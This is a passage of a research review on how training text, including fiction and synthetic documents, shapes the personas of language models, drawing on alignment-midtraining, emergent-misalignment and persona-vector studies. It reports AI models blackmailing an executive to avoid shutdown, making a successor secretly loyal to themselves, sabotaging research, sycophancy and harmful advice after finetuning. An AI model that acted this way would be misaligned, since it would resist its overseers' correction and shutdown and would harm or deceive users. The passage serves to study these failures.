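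To measure the effect, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. For the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, other language models wrote documents about AIs facing similar choices, with roughly 2,800 good and 2,800 bad examples per question. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether what a model learns from the documents carries over to new situations.

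The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, Tice and colleagues put every model through the same post-training and told it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the training data | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
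| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Before post-training, removing text about AI made misaligned choices less common, and adding good examples made them rare. Both results support Turner. Adding good examples worked far better than filtering, perhaps because many of the examples show an AI considering the misaligned action and explain why it decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such situations.

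The bad examples had much less effect. They raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and made no difference on the held-out ones, so there is no sign that the model learned a general lesson about AIs from them. A model that picks randomly between two options scores 50%, so the rise could mean that the model's preference for the good option weakened, not that it came to prefer the bad one. The bad examples may also have had less effect because ordinary web text already contains so many misbehaving AIs that another 1% adds little, while AIs that make a hard choice well are rare enough for 1% to change a great deal.

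Each figure comes from a single training run, because one run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The error bars, of 1 or 2 points, measure how much the answers varied across eight versions of the prompt, not how much the results would change if Tice and colleagues trained the same model again. The 6-point rise is therefore much less certain than the 36-point fall.

### Fiction was only part of the mixture

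None of these figures measures the effect of fiction alone. The synthetic documents included science fiction passages and film plot summaries, but also research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters, and the models were trained on all of them together. The filter removed news about AI as well as stories about HAL. Tice and colleagues showed that text about AI changes how a model answers questions about AI behaviour.

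They also tested stories alone in a smaller experiment, reported in an appendix. One set consisted of 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a benevolent AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a happy and steadfast AI companion. The other consisted of 28,872 new stories about a virtuous entity whose name was a new symbol added to the model's vocabulary. Both sets were added during midtraining and reduced misalignment much less than the mixed documents did. When a prompt told the model that it was the new entity, it made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, but it had also trained on filtered text, which may explain some of the improvement.

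The comparison also did not isolate the effect of fiction, because the mixed documents dealt with the same dilemmas as the test questions and the stories did not. Much of a story is plot, scenery and other characters, and the AI in these stories was often a minor figure. Tice and colleagues also suspect that a model of this size may be unable to apply lessons from everyday fictional settings to high-stakes decisions.

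The altered *Huckleberry Finn* may be the study's most interesting text on relationships, since it is a story about an AI companion. But the published comparison uses the same high-stakes dilemmas as before, so it cannot show whether the model became a more steadfast companion.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Anthropic had more success with stories. Its work began with a test in which Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

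In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it, some other part of training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in situations it did not cover the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap is largely responsible, because almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools such as an email account. They argue that the model treats the prompt in the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would. They think it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

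In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt called the AI something other than Claude. This makes sense if safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude and left other AI characters as pretraining had made them. It also fits the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues defend. Separately, misaligned behaviour declined during reinforcement learning even in a model that had received none of the new material, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning caused the misalignment.

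Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the expectations directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and then on a generic set of chat transcripts. They trained a comparison model on the transcripts alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in blackmail and similar tests, even though the stories were obviously fictional and did not target such scenarios.

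This is good evidence that stories about AI can reduce blackmail, but it does not show that other stories caused it. To test that, someone would have to remove the science fiction from the pretraining corpus, retrain the model and see whether the blackmail went away. Tice and colleagues have come closest, but their filter also removed non-fiction, and they used a different test. The name experiment suggests that some AI characters behave worse than Claude, but it does not show where their behaviour came from. The model could also have learned to blackmail from thrillers about human blackmailers or from research papers on AI risk.

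It is also unclear whether the helpful stories had to be about AI. The comparison model received no extra documents, so stories about decent people might have worked as well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that the Assistant can pick up traits from human characters too.

Press coverage of the result left out much of this uncertainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) presents the inferred cause as one the company had traced. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's broader wording, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would include essays and research papers as well as novels.

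### Stories about boundaries and composure

A later set of stories at Anthropic came closer to the subject of relationships. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories, roughly 30 million tokens, to demonstrate what they call good "mental health". The AI in them sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narration describes what it is thinking and how it deals with the situation. Many of the stories are just about a challenging conversation with a user.

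When Kutasov and colleagues added these stories to the documents they were already using, misaligned behaviour in blackmail and similar tests fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. For example, a rate of 30% with the documents alone would fall to between 10% and 23%. Training on a large collection of constitutional documents and positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories cannot account for all of that drop. In another run, a collection of more than 300 million tokens, only some of it fiction, reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%.

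An AI that stays calm with an upset user and keeps its boundaries is following a relational script, so this is the closest work yet to the experiment this subject needs. But the reported effects of these stories are on blackmail and other serious misconduct. It is not known whether the model also became better at setting boundaries with users or letting them leave a conversation.

Kutasov and colleagues chose the theme because models learn much about personas from human psychology, and they hoped that an emotionally healthy character would generalise as a healthy person might. They still think the theme matters but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect. A direct test would compare these stories with an equal number about AIs that are just as kind but easily flustered.

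The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues gave further training aimed at harmlessness to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them already trained on constitutional documents. The versions that did better before this training still did better after it. However, none of the four had trained on stories alone, so the evidence that the improvement lasts is stronger for the documents than for the stories.

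Anthropic also found a more efficient remedy than fiction. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas, which cut its average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to about 1%. The figures are not directly comparable with those for stories because the starting model was different, but a small amount of example conversation can clearly reduce misconduct a great deal.

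### How timing and distance change the effect

In Tice and colleagues' base models, misaligned examples had more influence when they came late in training than when they were spread throughout it, although Gerbner's theory of slow accumulation would suggest the reverse. Misaligned choices on matched questions reached 67% when the team saved the examples for midtraining and 74% when it added them in a short final stage after midtraining. Spreading the same kind of material throughout training produced only 51%, with about ten times as many tokens. The late examples also raised misaligned choices on held-out questions from 40% to 60% and 68%, respectively. The failure of bad examples to carry over to new situations therefore applies to early, diluted exposure, not to bad examples in general.

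Timing also mattered after post-training, which consisted of about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The model that had received bad examples throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of early exposure to bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to target. Yet the models that had received the bad examples late did worse than the baseline, at 42% and 43%. Nobody has a good explanation for the whole pattern. The good examples helped regardless of when they were introduced, and the model that had received them throughout pretraining made misaligned choices only 9% of the time after post-training.

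Heavier or conflicting post-training may weaken or remove such an effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that 2% of conflicting examples in later finetuning could override 190 million tokens of midtraining documents.

The effect is also weaker on tests less closely related to the subject of the documents. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained one version of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, and another version on as many of the bad ones. It then trained both to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on good documents still gave better answers than the one trained on bad documents, though the gap was smaller. In more realistic chat tests, the two models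 mostly scored about the same. When they carried out tasks, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without such documents.

In those chat tests, both models did at least as well as the one without the documents, even though one of them had been trained on stories and articles about AIs behaving badly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made the topic of alignment more prominent, however the AIs in them behaved. If the same were true of relationships, stories about possessive AI companions and stories about considerate ones could have similar effects. That would differ markedly from Bandura's research, in which rewards affected what people did.

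Tice and colleagues also gave their base models a personality test, which is the closest they came to measuring relational dispositions. The test has 8,000 multiple-choice questions and covers everyday traits such as agreeableness and extraversion, on which the models hardly differed. The model trained on good examples scored lower than the baseline on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but they conclude that documents about high-stakes dilemmas may have a fairly narrow effect on personality. A model might learn from such documents to accept being shut down but remain as clingy or as distant with users as before.

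Documents about values other than safety can shift those values in a model. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens as the answers, so their format may not be why they worked better. They were also more like policy papers than stories, and their advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. Still, if such documents can make a model more considerate towards animals, text about partings could plausibly change how it says goodbye.

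### Putting the percentages on one scale

The standardised difference for two percentages is Cohen's *h*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. For proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is the size of the difference

*h* = 2 arcsin(√*p*₁) − 2 arcsin(√*p*₂),

with the angles in radians. The formula gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 7% and a rise from 45% to 51% are both 6 points, but the first multiplies a rare behaviour by seven and the second barely changes a common one. Their *h* values are 0.34 and 0.12.

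| Change in misaligned behaviour | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|
| Bad examples throughout training, 45% to 51% | 0.12 |
| Text about AI filtered out, 45% to 31% | 0.29 |
| Bad examples only at the end, 45% to 74% | 0.60 |
| Good examples throughout training, 45% to 9% | 0.86 |
| Constitutional documents and stories, 65% to 19% | 0.97 |

Cohen suggested treating a *d* of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The average correlation of .107 in cultivation research corresponds to a *d* of about 0.22. Comparing effect sizes does not establish that bad examples affect a model about half as much as television affects a viewer, or that good examples affect it four times as much.

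The numbers do not support that ranking, because the correlation describes how thousands of people differ from one another, while the *h* of 0.86 describes how differently two models answered the same 2,671 questions. To get a comparable correlation, researchers would have to train many models on varying amounts of text about AI and check how closely the amount predicted each model's behaviour.

The amount of exposure also differs. Surveys compare people who happen to watch more or less television, and even the light viewers have seen a lot of it. Tice and colleagues chose the amount and wrote thousands of documents for each matched question. Segrin and Nabi would probably also have found a larger effect if they had shown students 2,800 stories about one marital quarrel and then asked how to settle a similar one. However, self-selection may have inflated Segrin and Nabi's correlations, and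 it cannot affect an experiment on training text.

Cohen's *h* is more useful for comparing results within one experiment. For instance, when both kinds of examples were spread throughout training, the good ones had about seven times the effect of the bad ones by this measure, compared with six times in percentage points. This comparison applies only to these questions and this model.

### More exposure, and more kinds of text

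The first of the five predictions was that more exposure shifts expectations, but only slightly. Anthropic's results support the first part, since blackmail kept declining as Kutasov and colleagues expanded their collection of documents to 350 million tokens. But the amount of text is a poor predictor by itself, because a little text late in training changed Tice and colleagues' base models more than a lot of text spread throughout.

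Bad examples throughout pretraining had a small effect, as the surveys of television viewers would suggest, but good examples had a very large one, possibly because they were newer to the model. Novelty may also explain why the telenovelas affected births in Brazil so quickly.

If a story's effect on a model depends on its novelty, adding more romance to a corpus that already contains plenty may hardly change how the model says goodbye. Stories in which an AI is warm and then lets the user leave might change it more, because such scenes are probably rarer. Nobody has tested either prediction.

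The second prediction was that a message has more effect when it recurs across genres than when it appears in only one. Tice and colleagues' mixture of papers, news and fiction worked better than their stories alone, and Kutasov and colleagues got better results from stories and documents together than from documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues also believe that varying the format of their documents helped. But Tice and colleagues' mixed documents were closer to the test questions than their stories were, and Kutasov and colleagues' added stories increased training by 30 million tokens. These differences could explain the results even if mixing genres had no benefit.

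A direct test would vary the genres while keeping the message and the number of tokens the same. One model could train only on science fiction in which an AI says a considerate goodbye, and another on the same goodbye in science fiction, news, memoir and advice. If Gerbner was right that a message has more influence when it recurs across genres, the second model should be more likely to let a user leave a conversation to go to bed.

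## How narrow training data produces a whole persona

The documents in those experiments mostly described the kinds of decisions that the tests measured. But finetuning can also change behaviour that the training examples never mention. For example, a developer who trains a chatbot to praise customers' ideas may also change how it answers a lonely user or says goodbye.

### From insecure code to general malice

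In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes argued for enslaving humans or gave malicious advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour across many subjects that appears after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

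Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four openly available models. They trained each one on 5,400 answers containing subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight of Betley's open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. When they trained copies on good advice about the same subjects, at most 0.42% of the answers were misaligned. The harmful content must be responsible, since finetuning alone did not produce the effect.

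In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got similar results by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and other subjects. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Four of the 44 prompts in their test come from vulnerable users, including one who thinks she is pregnant and whose partner has stopped replying. But the test checks for malice and for illegal or unethical advice, so a merely clingy reply to her would probably pass.

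The training examples do not have to be harmful. In a second study, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying the United States had 38 states.

They also trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's murderous Terminator. The finetuning had shown it only the good one, so it must have already learned about the murderous one from text about the films. This is one of the few results in which the character clearly came from fiction.

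### Persona selection as Bayes' rule

Marks and colleagues explain these results by asking what sort of character would give the replies in the training data. Someone who slips flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic than a careful helper is. According to their persona selection model, training on a reply gives more weight to characters likely to give it and less to others. The Assistant then takes on the other habits of the characters who gained weight.

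This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

*P*(*c* | *r*) = *P*(*r* | *c*) × *P*(*c*) / *P*(*r*)

*P*(*c*) is the weight on character *c* before training on reply *r*, and *P*(*c* | *r*) is the weight afterwards. *P*(*r* | *c*) is the chance that *c* would give the reply. *P*(*r*) is the average of that chance over all characters, weighted by *P*(*c*). A character gains weight if it is more likely than average to give the reply.

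As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has only two candidates for the Assistant, a caring professional weighted at 99% and a jealous lover weighted at 1%. In each training example, a user mentions plans to see friends and the reply asks them to stay and talk instead. The professional would reply this way 2% of the time and the lover 40% of the time, so each example multiplies the odds of the lover by 20. Suppose also that in 50% of conversations the lover would demand to know where the user has been, while the professional would do so in 1%.

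| Possessive replies in training | Weight on the jealous lover | Chance of demanding to know where the user has been |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 9% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% |

None of the training replies contains a demand to know where someone has been. Such demands become common because the character who asks people to stay in also asks where they have been.

The result depends on the context of the reply. If the user had asked the chatbot to play a jealous boyfriend, a professional playing along would be about as likely to give the possessive reply as a real jealous lover, so the weights would hardly change. Developers use this effect in a technique called inoculation prompting.

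By the same arithmetic, if extra romance novels raised the lover's starting weight from 1% to 5%, his odds would rise about fivefold, equivalent to only a little more than half of one possessive reply. Fiction would then matter mainly by teaching the model what jealous lovers are like, and once the model had learned that, more novels would add little. This is only a guess, because nobody has measured these starting weights in a real model.

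Real finetuning is also much slower than the table implies. Each example adjusts the network only slightly, and the examples in a dataset usually resemble one another, whereas the calculation treats each as independent evidence. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its speed.

### Traces of characters inside the network

If finetuning selects a character the model already knew, researchers should be able to find that character inside the network both before and after finetuning. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some traits correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can measure how far the activations extend in that direction. They can also push the activations along it, which is called steering, and see how the replies change.

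In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found such directions for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. Steering along one of them produced the matching behaviour. According to Marks and colleagues, the activations move along the same directions whether a trait comes from an instruction, from examples in the conversation or from finetuning. The persona selection model predicts this, because all three are evidence about who the Assistant is.

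Wang and colleagues looked for the source of emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after finetuning on bad answers, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

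The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature and describe its content as toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the finetuned versions. It was already more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, before the model misbehaved in any test. The descriptions explicitly mention fiction for four of the other nine features, which cover topics such as sarcasm and conflict in fan fiction.

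These features are good evidence that finetuning uses characters from pretraining, but weaker evidence that the characters came from fiction. This is because Wang and colleagues interpreted the features using a public collection of web pages, not the text they had used to train the autoencoder, and because real people also say toxic things.

### Reading about villains and answering like one

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features behind emergent misalignment in their four models. They found fan-encyclopaedia pages about villains, stories of domination and submission, and first-person accounts of abuse, but also sarcastic blog posts about politics. Many of these pages contain a relational script in which one person controls another and treats the other's objections as obstacles.

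They then finetuned three of the models on up to 1,000 of the pages, lightly cleaned up and presented as answers to suitable questions. This did not make the models reliably misaligned. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. In a parallel experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages. Finetuning on these raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, with far less incoherence. The model that had reached 4.6% with the original pages reached 10.4% with the new questions and answers, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages, so both the subject matter and the format contributed.

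Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the role of the Assistant rather than create a new one. If so, pretraining on many stories about jealous lovers might have little effect on how a chatbot treats its users until some of the replies used in post-training sounded like those characters. But the experiment used only a thousand pages and models that had already been post-trained, so it cannot rule out that millions of pages in pretraining have a direct effect. The machine-written answers may also have worked better because they resembled a model's usual writing. And *Story Imprinting* found that finetuning a model to write stories can change the Assistant.

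### Emotions extracted from stories

The most direct evidence about relationships comes from an Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 very short stories for each of 171 emotions, each with a character who feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector.

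The vectors affected which activities the model preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (*r* = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (*r* = −0.74).

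Steering showed that the vectors causally influence these choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, a model that chose an activity half the time would choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% of the time with "hostile" added.

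The vectors also changed how the model treated people. In one test prompt, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally disagreed politely and suggested ways to test the idea. When Sofroniew and colleagues turned up the "loving" vector, Claude called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint with intention. When they turned it down, Claude disagreed more bluntly. Training a chatbot to sound more affectionate might therefore also make it more reluctant to contradict people. But the "happy" and "calm" vectors increased sycophancy too, so the effect is not specific to love.

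In another prompt, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. Both the base model and the finished Claude expressed concern, but the base model also wrote that it was honoured and mentioned "maintaining our special connection". Post-training had moved the activations away from "jealous" and "elated" and towards "weary" and "gloomy", while "loving" stayed high.

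One prompt is not enough to show that the base model learned the role of a devoted companion from stories and that post-training partly removed it. Post-training also shifted emotions in much the same way on neutral questions (the two sets of changes correlated at 0.90), so Claude may not have learned anything specific about lonely users. Sofroniew and colleagues used stories to find the emotion vectors, but they got similar vectors from dialogues, so their method doesn't show that fiction taught the model these emotions. The same vectors were also active for characters other than the Assistant, which fits the view that the model learned them in pretraining.

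### How far a trait spreads

The persona selection model says that a trait should spread, but not how far. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often they did the same on others. They found that the two rates follow a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*₁)

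Here *p*₁ is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and *p*₂ the rate on another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. For a given pair of subjects, roughly the same α and β held for models of different sizes and from different developers. If β is 0.5 and α is −1, raising unsafe medical answers from 50% to 84% would raise unsafe answers on the other subject from 16% to 31%.

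For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so a model that flattered users in 84% of its answers about law would do so in about 84% of its answers about medicine, finance, security or sport. In a model they had left out of the calculation, Mukherjee and colleagues predicted sycophancy well (median *R*² = 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and unsafe advice less well (0.67).

Of the traits in these experiments, sycophancy is the closest to a relational goal, because a sycophantic model's replies tend to win approval whatever the subject. It spread almost completely, which suggests that flattery learned in one kind of conversation would also appear in conversations about a user's marriage. However, Mukherjee and colleagues tested unsafe answers on social advice but not sycophantic ones. Possessiveness might spread less, because it is hard to imagine a possessive answer to a question about tax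 law.

It is much harder to guess which traits a dataset will produce. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that each taught a model one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. Many contained only about 150 examples. Machine-learning researchers who read a selection of the datasets recognised a resulting behaviour 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same selection.

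People's poor predictions suggest that asking who would write such replies isn't enough to predict the effects of training. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with surprising effects, so people would probably do better with ordinary data. But the result still suggests that a developer could read a set of customer-service conversations, find nothing possessive in them, train on them, and end up with a more possessive chatbot.

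### Where the persona selection model may be incomplete

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their model explains. They worry about a streetlight effect, in which researchers look where it is easiest to see. Post-trained models reuse many features from pretraining, but features that post-training creates from scratch may be harder to interpret and so easier to miss.

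They also think it is too strong to say that finetuning only applies Bayes' rule. In one of their tests, a user is about to toss a coin to decide whether to ask Claude a probability question or ask for help poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It chose the result that led to the probability question 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time. In variations on this test, the base model usually gave each result a probability of around 50%. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote as the user.

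One possibility especially relevant to relationships is that a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged, and the model learns to switch between characters until it finds one the user responds to. The system as a whole would then have the relational goal of continued contact, even if none of its characters wanted the user to stay. Removing stories about jealous lovers from the training data would not fix this, because the goal would come from the training for engagement.

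The model may also be continuing a whole story in which the Assistant is one of the characters. Marks and colleagues mention *Breaking Bad*, whose hero starts out decent and becomes corrupt. In a romance, a polite stranger can gradually become devoted to the heroine. A chatbot that followed this plot would be following a relational script, and a test of its character in the first few messages would not reveal a problem.

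Other results do not fit a simple choice between characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), three models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight villains, including a vengeful prison guard. None of the villains' answers matched those of the models finetuned on insecure code. The Assistant persona may have broken down without another replacing it, or eight villains may have been too few to include the right one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

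The training method also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code drew on an existing misaligned persona when the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which restricts how the network can change, but not when they trained the whole network on the same data. This suggests that the persona selection model is not the full explanation, because under that model the same replies should be evidence for the same characters in both cases.

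Its usefulness may also change over time. Longer post-training gives a model more chance to learn behaviour that no character in its pretraining text showed. Marks and colleagues note that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and expect this to continue.

### Parallels in research on people

People also infer a whole character from very little. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch read students a short list of someone's traits and asked them to describe the person. Changing "warm" to "cold" made them much less likely to think the person generous, although the list did not mention generosity. Viewers presumably do the same with a character in a film. But Asch's students were judging somebody else, and nothing in his experiment suggests that they became colder themselves.

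Cultivation researchers found distrust of other people among heavy television viewers. This distrust goes beyond what any one programme depicts, but it is still a belief about the world. The surveys of romance viewers likewise covered love and marriage, but not whether viewers had taken on the unrelated habits of romantic heroes.

Research on people who play a character offers a closer parallel. In *The Proteus Effect* (2007), Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave people attractive or unattractive avatars in virtual reality. Those with attractive avatars stood closer to a stranger and told the stranger more about themselves. In a second experiment, people with taller avatars negotiated more confidently. Yee and Bailenson drew on the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people partly work out what they are like by observing their own behavior. His theory resembles the persona selection model,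 in which the Assistant's own replies are evidence about its character.

A model is therefore more like a film viewer during pretraining, when it learns to predict many characters, and more like a player during finetuning, when it practises being one. But the people in Yee and Bailenson's experiments brought their own personalities and memories into virtual reality and could take the headset off afterwards. Finetuning changes the network itself, which affects every later conversation with that version of the model.

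## Which characters readers and models take after

The third prediction was that people take after characters who resemble them, and that the Assistant should therefore learn more from fictional AIs and helpers than from human lovers. Most romances also contain a helper, usually a friend who listens to the heroine's troubles and tells her what to do, so the same novel could teach a chatbot two quite different ways of treating someone.

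### Resembling a character and wanting to be one

Perceived similarity is a reader's judgement that a character is like them. Identification means taking on a character's point of view and aims while following a story. *Empowering Stories*, a study of how strong protagonists affect readers' sense of control, uses the psychologist Keith Oatley's account, in which readers adopt a character's goals and plans and then feel emotions as events help or hinder those plans. For example, a reader who identifies with a jilted heroine wants her lover to call. Wishful identification is the desire to be like a character, and it can last after the story ends. A shy teenager may wish to be like a confident spy without seeing any resemblance.

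In a 2005 survey by Cynthia Hoffner and Martha Buchanan, young adults wished more strongly to be like television characters whose attitudes they thought they shared. As with the surveys of romance viewers, causation could run either way, because people may assume that a character they admire shares their opinions.

### What happens when researchers change the character

Stories influence people's attitudes and behaviour. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 63 randomised comparisons between people who watched or heard a story and people who did not. The stories moved attitudes about 0.28 standard deviations towards their message, and behaviour about 0.21. To test whether similarity to the main character adds to this effect, researchers write versions of a story that differ only in who that character is.

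Making a character more like the reader usually has little effect. A systematic review by Anneke de Graaf and colleagues, cited in *Hey, that could be me* (Ooms, Hoeks and Jansen, 2019), found that such changes hardly ever affected identification, absorption or persuasion. Cohen and colleagues later tested four kinds of similarity, and none had an effect. Chen and colleagues ran two nearly identical experiments matching the character's age and gender to the reader's. The match had an effect in the first, about caffeine overdose, but not in the second, about diabetes.

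Ooms and colleagues suspected that many earlier experiments had varied traits irrelevant to the plot, so they chose cancer as their subject, because age and sex affect a reader's risk. The narrator was either a woman with breast cancer or a man with testicular cancer, and was either 22 or 50 years old. The 324 students and 258 older adults each read one version. The narrator's gender made almost no difference. The table gives average identification on a scale from 1 to 7.

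| Readers | Narrator aged 22 | Narrator aged 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Students (average age 21) | 4.91 | 4.48 |
| Older adults (average age 57) | 4.55 | 4.04 |

Ooms and colleagues attribute the first row to similarity, since the students identified more with the character of their own age. But the older adults also identified more with the 22-year-old, and by about as much (0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 for the students). A simpler explanation for both rows is that readers of any age may find advanced cancer more upsetting at 22 than at 50.

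Readers who felt similar to the narrator did report more identification and absorption. But an absorbing story may itself make readers feel similar to its hero. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* describes an experiment that varied how similar the character was to the reader. Students read about a student who lived either with her parents or in student housing. Those with the same living arrangements felt more similar to her but did not identify with her more than the other students did.

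One exception is *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion* (Hoeken, Kolthoff and Sanders, 2016), which reports two experiments with 120 people each, using stories about a lawyer and a family doctor. Both the story's point of view and the reader's field of study influenced identification. A shared profession may matter more than a shared age because it brings shared aims. Nearly all of this research also relies on questionnaires that people fill in after reading, and Tukachinsky Forster, in *Character Engagement and Identification*, notes growing doubts about whether these measure identification properly.

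The third prediction is therefore weak for human readers. People feel closer to some characters than to others, but an author gains little influence over an audience by deliberately matching a character to it.

### Bees, crows and other tracers

Researchers can measure imitation in a model directly instead of asking about it. *Story Imprinting*, from the research group Truthful AI, tests whether finetuning on stories leads the Assistant to take on traits from human characters, and from which characters.

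To make each story, the Truthful AI team has a language model write a dialogue between two people, one of whom has a particular trait. A model then adds narration around the dialogue. In most of the experiments, the team presents the story as the Assistant's answer to a user who asked for a story without mentioning the trait. The stories are typically 500 to 1,000 words long and have little plot, so they are much simpler than published fiction.

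Many of the traits are deliberately absurd, which makes them easier to trace to the stories. In one set of stories, a helpful character who hears "don't do that" starts putting facts about bees into every reply. A model might become ruder or warmer after finetuning for many reasons, but if it brings up bees when a user says not to put hot dogs on a barbecue menu, only the stories would explain it.

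### Revenge after an insult

The first experiment used a relational script for dealing with hostility. In it, a helper gives good advice until the other person insults them, then stays outwardly friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The team finetuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 stories, of which none, 100 or 2,000 followed the script. In the rest, both people stayed polite.

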